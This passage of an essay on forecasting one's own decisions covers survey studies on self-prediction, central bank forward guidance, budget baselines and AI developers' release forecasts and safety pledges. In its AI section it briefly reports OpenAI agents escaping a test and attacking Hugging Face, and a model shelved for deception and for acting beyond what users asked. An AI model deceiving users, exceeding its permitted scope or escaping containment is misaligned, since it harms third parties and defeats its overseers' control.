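| Sing the national anthem over the phone | 52 | 44% | 42% | 68% |
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 29% | 33% | 67% |

The people who made predictions about the charity request overestimated how often they would agree by 44 percentage points when measured against the control group, but by only 17 points when measured against what they later did. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". In the other two experiments, people predicted that they would mostly refuse, and they mostly did, although most of the control group agreed. In all three experiments, people tended to predict the more respectable answer, and their behaviour shifted in the same direction.

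Each group had only about 45 people, so the difference between 31% and 4% is roughly 14 people against 2. Later experiments had mixed results. In an experiment with only 56 participants before the 1984 US presidential election, all of the students who were asked whether they would vote said yes. Of those students, 87% voted, compared with 62% of a control group. A study of 1,139 Seattle voters in 1986 found no increase in turnout, which was 86% among those who made predictions and 87% among the rest. Spangenberg and Greenwald point out that turnout was already so high that it had little room to rise.

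In a 1987 primary election, 75% of people who seldom voted predicted they would vote, but few of them did. Spangenberg and Greenwald suspect that many of these people knew they probably wouldn't vote and said yes because it was the acceptable answer. If so, some people's predictions about their own conduct don't reflect what they intend to do.

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests involving 54,985 participants. To compare studies of different kinds of behaviour, they divided the difference between the groups in each study by how much individuals varied. The average effect of asking was 0.24 on this scale, and it fell to 0.15 when they allowed for the likelihood that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Sherman's charity experiment had an unusually large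 effect, about 0.75 on the same scale.

The average effect was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them, and 0.31 among students but 0.12 among other people. It shrank as more time passed between the question and the behaviour. Wood and colleagues found no reliable effect for risky or undesirable behaviour, and little support for any of the main explanations of the effect, such as the idea that people act on their predictions to avoid the discomfort of being inconsistent.

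A separate review of randomised trials on health alone had found an effect of just 0.09. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded in a commentary on Wood and colleagues' review that the case for using such questions to improve public health was limited.

*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) then added ten newer trials to the health review. Across all 43 trials, with about 104,000 people, the average effect was 0.06. Six of the trials were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance and could not easily choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. These six, with 59,053 participants, had an average effect of −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other 37 averaged 0.09.

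About two thirds of the people in the preregistered trials came from a single British study of bowel cancer screening. Researchers sent 39,538 people a letter saying that a screening test was on its way, and included a questionnaire about attitudes and intentions for half of them. The questionnaire did not increase the number who took the test. Miles and colleagues nevertheless regard the effect as real but small and inconsistent. They found an average effect of 0.07 in the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias, so the result depends on which trials one trusts most.

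The null results are also less directly relevant to predictions than to intentions. The newer health trials mostly used questions about attitudes, intentions or past behaviour, whereas Sherman asked people what they would do. In Wood and colleagues' review, prediction questions had an average effect of 0.29 and intention questions had an average effect of 0.12, though the difference was not statistically significant. A large preregistered trial with one group asked only for a prediction would test Sherman's finding better than another questionnaire about attitudes.

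## Since 1997: How central banks and budget offices forecast official decisions

A central bank cannot forecast inflation without assuming something about its own behaviour. When it raises its interest rate, borrowing costs more, people spend less and prices rise more slowly. This can take a year or two, so inflation two years from now depends partly on rates the bank has not yet set. Budget offices have a similar difficulty with taxes and spending, except that a legislature or government makes those decisions rather than the forecaster.

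### Three assumptions about the bank's own rate

Suppose a central bank's interest rate is 3% and its inflation target is 2%. Its economists expect inflation in two years to be 3% if the interest rate stays at 3%, 2.5% if it rises to 3.5%, and 2% if it rises to 4%.

The simplest solution is to assume that the interest rate stays where it is. The Bank of England, Sweden's Riksbank and Norway's Norges Bank have all published forecasts on this basis. Such a conditional forecast may be correct about what would happen if the rate stayed the same, but it is a poor guide to what will happen, because a bank that wants 2% inflation and expects 3% will probably change its rate.

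A bank can instead use the rate that financial markets expect. If traders expect 3.5%, the bank publishes the inflation it forecasts at that rate, say 2.5%. This forecast is also conditional, but since 2.5% is above the target, readers may conclude that the bank will raise its rate further than traders expect. The method is slightly circular, because the traders' expectation is a guess about what the bank will do.

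The third solution is for the bank to publish the path it expects its own interest rate to follow, here a rise to 4%, and an inflation forecast consistent with that path.

The first two methods are conditional, so they don't require act credences. But if the bank dropped the condition and forecast average inflation of 2.4%, with 3% and 4% as the only rates it might choose, the formula Spohn used would give a probability of 0.6 that it will choose 4%.

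Four banks have adopted versions of the third method.

| Bank | First published | What it publishes | How it describes the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 1997 | A path for short-term interest rates | A projection that depends on how the economy develops |
| Norges Bank | 2005 | A path for its policy rate | A forecast that will change if the outlook changes |
| Riksbank | 2007 | A path for its policy rate | "A forecast, not a promise" |
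| US Federal Reserve | 2012 | A dot for each policymaker's projection | Each policymaker's view of the appropriate rate |

For years the Riksbank also drew bands around its path, based on the size of past forecasting errors, to show how likely the rate was to differ from the path by a given amount. These bands come close to published act credences. The bank was estimating its own future conduct from a statistical record, as Ruth's sister might estimate Ruth's.

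The Federal Reserve's dots are harder to classify. The Fed has 19 policymakers, 12 of whom vote at any one time, and each dot shows the rate that one of them thinks would be right, not the rate she expects the committee to set. A policymaker who expected to lose the vote could submit a rate that she thought the committee would probably not choose. A dot can also show an outcome that the policymaker thinks is less likely than not. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, explained in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026) that his colleagues had submitted the scenario they thought more likely than any other. If a policymaker sees a 40% chance of one rate rise, a 35% chance of none and a 25% chance of two, her dot will show one rise, although she sees a 60% chance of some other number.

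### Forecasting a rate and promising one

In December 2008 the Fed cut its rate almost to zero and could not usefully cut it much further. It began to issue "forward guidance", public statements about where its rate was likely to go. At first it said the rate would probably stay exceptionally low "for some time". In August 2011 it changed this to "at least" mid-2013, and in January 2012 it moved the date to late 2014.

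*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that "late 2014" could be either a prediction or a commitment. The Fed might be predicting that the economy would still be weak then and that the Fed would respond in its usual way, which the paper calls Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi. Or the Fed might be promising to keep its rate low until then even if the economy recovered sooner, which the paper calls Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself bound to the mast.

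The two kinds of guidance can have opposite effects. People may spend less if they hear a forecast that the economy will stay weak for three years, but more if they hear a promise that loans will stay cheap even after the recovery begins.

But a promise of this kind is hard to keep. Suppose a central bank faces a slump this year and expects a recovery next year, and its rate is already zero. If it makes no promise, the slump does 10 units of harm. Next year the bank raises the rate to 2%, as it normally would in a recovery, which does no further harm. If the bank instead promises to keep the rate at zero next year as well, and people believe it, they spend more now and this year's harm falls to 4. Keeping the promise then pushes inflation above the target next year, which does 3 units of harm. The total is 7 instead of 10, so the promise is worth making.

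When next year comes, however, this year's benefit is in the past and can't be lost. Keeping the promise does 3 units of harm and breaking it does none, so the bank has reason to break it. If people see this coming, they won't believe the promise, and this year's harm will be 10 after all. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Campbell and colleagues trace it to a 1977 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott.

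A promise may not reduce harm if people only partly believe it. Let r be the probability people give to the bank's keeping its word, and suppose this year's harm is 10 − 6r. Keeping its word adds 3, so the total harm is 13 − 6r. If the bank promises nothing, the harm is 10. So if r is below 0.5, making the promise and keeping it does more harm than promising nothing.

The bank's problem resembles Professor Procrastinate's, but it doesn't involve weakness of will. The bank will raise its rate because, by then, that will be best for the economy. As Campbell and colleagues note, the public will want it to break the promise too, so nobody has much reason to hold it to its word. The bank can't bind itself, so it has to rely on its reputation. In the example, it will keep the promise only if the harm from losing its reputation would be greater than 3.

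A central bank can limit the harm by attaching conditions to its promise. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the 2012 paper and was then president of the Chicago Fed, had proposed that the Fed pledge to keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The Fed adopted a similar rule in December 2012, with thresholds of 6.5% and 2.5%.

The same paper also examined how people had understood the Fed's earlier guidance. If an announcement leads traders to expect higher rates only because it shows that the Fed has become stricter, forecasters should predict more unemployment and less inflation. In data from before the 2008 crisis, they predicted the opposite. They seem to have thought that the Fed had seen signs of a stronger economy, which means they were treating its announcements at least partly as forecasts. A follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic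 Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017), attributed these reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. But it left much of the market movement on announcement days unexplained, so the Fed may sometimes have made promises that people believed.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

The rate rises that followed the inflation of 2021 were the hardest test so far.

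| Forecast | Rate expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, March 2021 (median dot) | 0.1% at the end of 2023 | 5.25% to 5.5% |
| Norges Bank, September 2021 | About 1.7% at the end of 2024 | 4.5% |
| Federal Reserve, December 2021 (median dot) | 0.9% at the end of 2022 | 4.25% to 4.5% |
| Riksbank, February 2022 | No rise from 0% before the second half of 2024 | First rise in April 2022, 4% by September 2023 |

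The Riksbank had expected to start raising its rate in the second half of 2024, but by then it had already raised the rate and begun to cut it again. In the early 2010s it had erred in the opposite direction, repeatedly forecasting increases and then cutting the rate, which went below zero in 2015.

A central bank's rate forecast can fail because the bank misjudges the economy or because it misjudges how it will respond, so these misses do not show that central bankers are bad at predicting their own choices. In December 2021, the Fed's policymakers expected inflation of 2.6% in 2022, and it turned out to be more than twice as high. Under a well-known rule of thumb, a central bank raises its rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation. By that rule, the inflation error was large enough to account for the whole error in the rate forecast.

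More recent dots have also moved quickly. According to the newsletter *Weekly Update*, all 19 policymakers expected in March 2026 that the Fed's rate would end the year no higher than its range at the time, 3.5% to 3.75%. By June, after a war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, only nine did. The median projection for the end of the year rose from 3.4% in March to 3.8% in June (InvestingLive, 2026). The Fed raised its rate in September and kept it at 3.75% to 4% in October (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The middle of that range is close to the June median and about half a point above the March one.

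The fairest way to judge the Fed's projections is to compare them with other people's forecasts, since almost everyone underestimated inflation in 2021. In *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, Engstrom (2026) found that at many horizons the Fed's projections have been more accurate than the average forecast in surveys, standard statistical models and several measures based on market prices. This is some evidence that policymakers know things about their future decisions that outsiders do not, as Hájek would expect.

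### Whether the public hears a promise

If traders took the dots for firm commitments, an unexpected change in the dots should change their expectations by the same amount. Economists including Thomas King and Stefania D'Amico tested this in *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), using surveys that had asked people to predict the median dot. Between 2015 and 2026, when the median was 0.25 points higher than expected, market expectations rose by only about 0.05 points that day. Over the next two quarters, the total rise reached about 0.18 points, and the actual rate ended up higher by roughly the same amount, although these later estimates are very uncertain.

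The economists conclude that traders see the dots as uncertain conditional forecasts. The small first reaction doesn't prove this, because traders who took the dots for promises but doubted the Fed would keep them might react the same way. But the reaction was almost as strong when the economists controlled for surprises in the Fed's forecasts of growth and inflation. So traders seem to learn from the dots how the Fed would respond to a given state of the economy, not just what it thinks the economy will do.

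Private forecasters may still rely on the dots too much. The Fed updates them only once a quarter, and Engstrom found that they can become outdated in between. He concludes that official guidance can make forecasts more accurate on average while slowing people's response to news.

Households have less practice than traders at reading such statements. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said repeatedly that the conditions for raising its rate were unlikely to be met until 2024 at the earliest, but it raised the rate in May 2022. The bank had worded its statement as a conditional forecast rather than a promise, but many people missed the condition and took out mortgages believing that rates would not rise for years. In November 2022 the bank's governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to those who had acted on what the bank said and now regretted it.

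A central bank may also feel bound by its own forecast. In 2020 the Fed said it expected to keep interest rates near zero until the labour market had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to go moderately higher. Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, a speech to other central bankers, said that guidance in 2021 might well have slowed the response to inflation. He cites Christina Romer and David Romer, who think the episode supports the view that guidance can keep a central bank from reacting quickly. If they are right, for a few months the Fed kept rates low partly because it had forecast that it would, and inflation was higher as a result. It is difficult to be sure, because the Fed also believed that the inflation would soon pass, which alone would have been a reason to wait.

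### Budgets that assume nobody changes the law

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal taxes, spending and debt for the next ten years. A 1985 budget law, since amended, generally requires it to assume that current laws will stay the same. If a tax cut is due to expire in three years, the CBO's projections include the added revenue from its expiry, even if almost everyone in Washington expects Congress to extend it. This baseline is meant to give Congress a fixed point for measuring what a new law would cost, and the CBO does not present it as a prediction.

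A baseline that predicted Congress's behaviour would be a poor measure of what a new law costs. Most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals, for example, were due to expire after 2025. In 2025 Congress passed a law that made many of them permanent. The CBO estimated that the law would cost about $3.4 trillion over ten years compared with current law. Compared with a baseline that assumed the tax cuts would continue, which the Senate preferred, it would reduce deficits by about $0.4 trillion. A forecaster who predicts an extension makes it look free, and so makes it easier to pass.

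The rule that forecasts must assume current law won't change can cause large errors. In January 2001 the CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, but the government ran deficits totalling about $6 trillion. Recessions explain part of the difference, but tax cuts, wars and other spending that Congress approved later explain most of it. Legislators can also exploit the rule by giving a tax cut an expiry date they don't expect to take effect, which makes it look cheaper.

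The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, assumes that ministers will carry out their stated policies, whereas the CBO assumes that legislators will leave current law unchanged. The OBR's forecasts therefore include measures that ministers have announced but Parliament has not yet passed. The law forbids the OBR to consider the effects of alternative policies.

Fuel duty shows the weakness of this assumption. For years, the government's stated policy was to raise the duty with inflation, and the OBR's forecasts included the extra revenue. Every year from 2011 to 2025, the government cancelled or postponed the rise. The main rate fell from 57.95 pence a litre in March 2011 to 52.95 pence in 2025. Anyone who went by the record would have predicted another freeze. The OBR pointed out the pattern but could not build it into its central forecast.

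Some intentions are too vague to forecast from. In January 2024 Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, told a House of Lords committee that calling the government's spending plans for later years a work of fiction was generous, because someone at least bothers to write fiction. The government had given a total for those years without saying what each department would get.

Under the strong thesis, either office could still predict what politicians will do because, like Ruth's sister, it doesn't make the decisions itself. But their forecasts leave out the probabilities of those decisions, which suits a reader who is still deliberating. A legislator choosing whether to extend a tax cut needs to know how the debt will change with and without the extension, and the probability that she will vote for it doesn't help her. An investor who wants to know how much the government will borrow does need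 those probabilities.

### Whether anyone gave the philosophers' reason

Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, came closest to the philosophers' argument. In a speech at the Mansion House, King (2006) said the Bank did not say where interest rates would go next "for the simple reason that we don't know". He said its committee made a fresh judgement every month and did not decide in advance, so hints about later decisions would deceive markets into thinking that plans existed.

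King was mainly saying that the Bank had no intention that it could report, though his remark resembles Ginet's view. The Bank could still have had credences about its decisions, as Ruth could on Tuesday. King also said that markets could form judgements about future rates if they knew the Bank's target and its analysis of the economy. The Bank knew both, so it could have formed the same judgements. Most of the decisions were also months away, so Levi would have allowed the Bank to predict them.

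Warsh objects to guidance because he thinks it commits policymakers. In a 2025 speech published by the Hoover Institution, he warned that policymakers who reveal their forecasts can become "prisoners of their own words". As chairman he has argued that "quasi-commitments" on rates limit the Fed's freedom when it decides. In June 2026 he declined to submit a rate projection, or "dot", so the Fed published 18 instead of 19, and he set up a review of its communications. He said his colleagues had filled in their dots with pencils that had big erasers (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*).

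Warsh also refuses to say what the Fed would do if inflation turned out high or low, on the grounds that nobody understands the economy well enough to give a reliable rule. His reason differs from the philosophers', which would allow such conditional statements because they don't require assigning a probability to one's own choice. He also worries about what he calls a hall of mirrors, in which investors watch the Fed for clues while the Fed watches market prices for information, and both miss what is happening in the economy. This problem arises because forecasts influence the evidence they are based on, and it would remain even if the Fed could predict its own decisions perfectly.

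Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, raises a different difficulty. *Warsh's Forward Guidance Paradox* quotes him as asking, in an interview with the *Financial Times*, "Who are we to try to put some binding constraints on future committees?" Votes on the Fed's committee rotate every year and its members eventually leave. A policymaker who projects the right rate for two years from now may have no vote by then, so her projection is partly a forecast of other people's decisions, not only her own.

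## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' forecasts of what they will build and release

AI companies also publish forecasts that depend partly on their own decisions. Whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, builds a certain system by a certain date depends on how difficult the research is, how much money and computing power OpenAI puts into it, and whether it decides to stop. Unlike central banks, AI companies have not settled on standard formats for such forecasts, so a single statement can mix a plan, a hope and a prediction.

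### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave target dates for two systems (OpenAI, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI wanted to have an AI "research intern" that could meaningfully speed up its researchers, and by March 2028, a "fully automated AI researcher". Pachocki called these "internal goals" and said OpenAI was organising its work around them but might be quite wrong about the dates.

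Sam Altman, the chief executive, called both dates "plausible" and added that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Answering questions later, he described the 2028 date as "our intention, our goal". Within an hour, the two men had given an intention and a prediction, but no probability. The closest they came was "plausible", which could mean 0.2 or 0.7.

Some journalists made the statements sound firmer. Bellan (2025) replaced "plausible" with "will" in the title *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, and a reporter for The Information wrote of Pachocki's "very specific prediction".

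OpenAI's next forecast was weaker. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) listed an automated researcher among the company's three main goals in *Built for broad benefit*, but they predicted less than full automation. They stated an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This wording does at least separate OpenAI's goal from its forecast.

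In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached the first goal. The company defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This fits the definition, which includes human direction.

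Neither man had given this definition when they presented the goal, so anyone checking the forecast had to use a definition that OpenAI published with the result. The success is also weak evidence of how well OpenAI predicts itself, because OpenAI had organised its research around the date. Reaching the goal shows that it was achievable and that OpenAI kept pursuing it. In the same post, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028, without the earlier "may".

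### What a forecast implies about the company's own pace

On the day OpenAI repeated the 2028 date, Pachocki published a separate post on the dangers of fast progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He is partly predicting his own company's choices. If OpenAI slows down in 2027, it might not have its automated researcher by March 2028, and it has not said whether the date allows for this.

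If OpenAI published probabilities, readers could use the formula from Spohn's argument to find out. Suppose a firm gives itself a 0.5 chance of building some system by a certain date, a 0.6 chance if it keeps its pace and a 0.1 chance if it slows down. (These numbers are invented, as are the other probabilities in this section.) Its credence that it will keep its pace is then

(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.8.

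The firm's numbers imply a 0.2 chance that it will slow down, even if it has never mentioned the possibility. If it announced an overall chance of 0.6 instead, it would be treating its own pace as certain. That would be a conditional forecast with the condition left out, like an inflation forecast based on an unstated assumption that interest rates won't change. An overall chance of 0.65 would imply a credence of 1.1 that the firm will keep its pace, which is impossible, so at least one of the three numbers would have to be wrong.

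With more than two options, the formula gives only a range. Suppose the firm's chance is 0.6 if it keeps its pace, 0.3 if it slows down and 0 if it stops. An overall chance of 0.5 could mean that the firm gives a probability of 0.67 to keeping its pace and 0.33 to slowing down, or 0.83 to keeping its pace and 0.17 to stopping, or something in between.

It can also be hard to tell whether a company has slowed down, because it can slow work on its most advanced models while using almost as much computing power as before. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) In August it put extra security restrictions on its Astra model. The computing power it used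 for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59.2% in a week, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

A company's pace may also depend on its rivals. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI leaders that the industry may need to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would lose too much. If a firm will slow down only if its rivals agree to, and it puts the probability of their agreeing at 0.2, it can put its own probability of keeping its pace at 0.8. Spohn's later work allows this way of predicting one's own future choices. But the prediction is hard to make if the rivals are waiting to see what the firm does.

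### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Both articles describe the October release as a plan and mention no probability.

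OpenAI changed its mind, as Ruth would if she intended to take the job and then declined it. Anyone inside or outside the company who had predicted an October release was wrong. OpenAI had a model that it could have released but decided wasn't safe enough, which is different from failing to finish a product on time.

Before the tests, a forecaster would have had to estimate how the model would do and how OpenAI would respond. Suppose she thought the model had a 0.7 chance of passing, and that OpenAI would release it with probability 0.95 if it passed and 0.2 if it failed. Her credence in a release would have been

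0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.725.

The 0.7 is a prediction about a machine, and OpenAI's staff could make it without predicting any of their own choices. The 0.2 is a prediction about what OpenAI does when a model fails, and she would have a reason to lower it after September.

Judging developers only by how often they keep to their release dates would be a mistake, because developers with the lowest standards might do best. If OpenAI had treated October as a commitment, it would also have had a reason to release a model that its own safety staff considered deceptive. Warsh has the same worry about central bankers who feel bound by their forecasts.

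### What $1.4 trillion in commitments covered

In the October 2025 livestream, Altman said that OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, "about a $1.4 trillion total financial obligation" over many years. He said the company also aspired to build another gigawatt every week, for about $20 billion each, but was "not committing to this yet". Building at that pace would cost roughly $1 trillion a year.

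The distinction soon became less clear. In November, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion" over eight years, in a post that ITPro and Reuters reported. His wording could include commitments OpenAI had not yet made, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company had "signed up to" the whole amount. In January, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced that she had asked Altman when OpenAI would seek taxpayers' help to meet its commitments (*Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026).

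OpenAI then gave investors a lower figure for computing spending, $600 billion, which later rose again. One increase reportedly took it to $750 billion (Hess, 2026). The *Financial Times* found a larger figure, $856 billion, in a July presentation for a computing deal (Stan, 2026).

| Date of figure | Amount | Period | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | "Many years" | Total financial obligation |
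| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Commitments that OpenAI was "looking at" |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Target for spending on computing |
| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | To 2030 | Projected spending on computing |
| July 2026, presentation | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing and infrastructure |

The original commitment covered eight years and the February target five, so Futurism was comparing different periods when it described the target as well under half of the commitment. If OpenAI spread $1.4 trillion evenly over eight years, it would spend $875 billion in five. The February target was about 31% below that, and the July presentation almost reversed the cut. OpenAI may have planned to spend more in the later years, in which case the cut was smaller. Stan warns that the July presentation may count more kinds of spending than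 the February target did.

OpenAI has signed contracts to spend $730.4 billion, about half of the original $1.4 trillion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). This figure counts some contracts at their maximum value, although OpenAI may end up buying less under them. For most of the total, nobody has disclosed whether OpenAI can cancel.

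Anthropic, which makes Claude, has signed contracts worth $671.5 billion, and AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable. These contracts include minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computing power. It can end those agreements if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Based on the companies' disclosures, Anthropic has therefore made a larger binding commitment than OpenAI, although OpenAI's total is higher.

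OpenAI's suppliers can change their plans too. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a $30 billion stake instead.

Even a non-cancellable contract commits a company only to paying for computing power. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model, it used most of the freed capacity for other models. Such contracts are therefore good evidence of what a company will spend, but weaker evidence that it will keep training its most advanced models at full speed.

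### Whether a company is a single deliberator

Hájek thinks that if the strong thesis is true of people, it should also be true of groups that deliberate. But in a company, the people who forecast a decision can be different from those who make it. If an analyst at an AI company thinks there is a 0.8 probability that its managers will keep the current pace, she is in the same position as Ruth's sister.

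One could still treat the whole company as one agent, which would then have act credences while it deliberated, like Ruth and her phone in Liu and Price's example. The people in a company may also disagree. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go.

The thesis could still apply to each person who takes part in a decision. Suppose three people decide by majority vote whether to release a model, and one of them, Mei, hasn't made up her mind. She thinks each of the others has a 0.8 chance of voting for release, whatever the other does. If she votes for release, it fails only if both others vote against it, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. If she votes against release, it passes only if both others vote for it, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under the strong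 thesis, Mei can give both conditional forecasts but no single probability between them. A forecast of 0.8, for example, would imply that she has a credence of 0.5 that she will vote for release.

This matters less when more people vote. If Mei had ten colleagues instead of two, each with the same 0.8 chance of supporting the release, her vote would decide the result only if they split five to five, which has a probability of about 0.03. Her two conditional forecasts would differ by only that amount, and she could predict the result almost as precisely as an outsider with the same information. But if she decided alone, her forecasts would be 1 for choosing to release the model and 0 for choosing not to.

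### When a chief executive forecasts a decision of his own

The thesis is therefore most relevant to a leader with the final say. Suppose a chief executive says there is an 80% chance that his company will keep its pace next year. Vavova might object that he is treating his own choice like a lottery. Keeping that pace also takes many decisions, and he may be making one of them now. If he is considering whether to pause a training run today, his forecast for next year can imply a probability for today's choice, as happened with Ruth's prediction that she would drive to work.

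A defender of such forecasts can reply that most of the decisions haven't been made yet. The chief executive doesn't yet know what safety tests will find or what rivals and governments will do, but he can estimate how he would respond. Levi would let him predict these later choices. Even for today's choice, Levi's rule only forbids him to use the probability that he will make it in valuing his own options. Investors and regulators could still use that probability to plan.

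This reply works well for a decision two years away but less well for one he will make this week, because his answer may change as soon as he thinks more about it. For a decision that close, he would do better to say what he intends and what would change his mind, and to publish a conditional forecast for each option.

Altman came close to doing the first of these in the 2025 livestream, when users asked whether OpenAI would keep an older model, GPT-4o. He said that OpenAI had "no plans" to retire it, but would not promise to keep it forever. A customer deciding whether to build a product on GPT-4o would also want to know how likely OpenAI was to change its mind, which Altman didn't say.

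### What an outside forecaster can use

An outsider can start a forecast from how often companies meet their targets. Altman mentioned OpenAI's past failures but didn't say how much they had lowered his confidence. A company that sets a date and organises its work around it could easily rely too heavily on its current intentions. Poon and colleagues' participants did so, although they were predicting personal tasks.

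Suppose AI companies have met half of the targets they called plausible about two years in advance. An outsider should then start with a probability of 0.5 that a company will meet a new target of this kind, however confident the company sounds, and adjust for how the target differs from the earlier ones. The company's statement is evidence about what it will do, just as the fact that the man in Damascus is inclined to go to Aleppo is evidence about where he will go.

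Outsiders can also consider what the company will want when the time comes to act. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, about a 2023 OpenAI essay, complains that the company only said it would do everything right at some indefinite later point. The post does allow that an AI company might have real reasons to change its behaviour later. A forecaster can ask whether competition will be weaker by then, or whether contracts will have made slowing down more expensive.

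However, the company has better information about its own work. OpenAI was releasing new models within weeks of each other, so an outsider in mid-September 2026 would have thought an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra very likely. But OpenAI's staff could see test results that outsiders could not, so AI developers may often predict themselves better than outsiders can, as Engstrom found for the Fed. Testing this would require forecasts with probabilities and definitions fixed in advance. OpenAI gave neither for its research intern, but it could still give both for the automated researcher before March 2028.

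## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' safety pledges as predictions, intentions or commitments

AI developers also publish statements about what they will do if their models become dangerous. Readers can usually tell whether one is a prediction, an intention or a commitment by asking what supports it, what would count as failure and who could complain. The answers can change when a company revises its wording, as Anthropic did in 2026.

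### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, was level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required stricter precautions, and Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models were advancing faster than its precautions. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

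In the same document, Anthropic said it would forecast what each new model could do before training it, including how likely the model was to reach the next level. It called these forecasts "not hard commitments" and said they were only meant to inform its executives, its board and others with a stake in the decision.

The promise to pause rested on a decision, and some actions would clearly break it, such as training a level 3 model without level 3 security. But only people inside the company could hold Anthropic to it. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It did not accept ordinary competition as an excuse, and wrote that danger from other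 companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable.

Anthropic soon began to revise the details. In October 2024 it admitted several small lapses, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also extended the interval between tests to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, reasoning that few employees could do so. Eight days later it applied level 3 protections for the first time.

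In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The table compares the first version with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| Subject | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "We commit to pause" if precautions fall behind | Will delay in two situations that depend on competitors; "would strongly consider" pausing in others |
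| Precautions for more dangerous models | Conditions for further training or release | Plans for Anthropic, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry |
| Safety goals with dates | None of this kind | Public goals, "not hard commitments" |
| Reports on risk | Publish test results where possible | Publish a full report every three to six months |
| Changes to the policy | Board approval after consulting the trust | The same |

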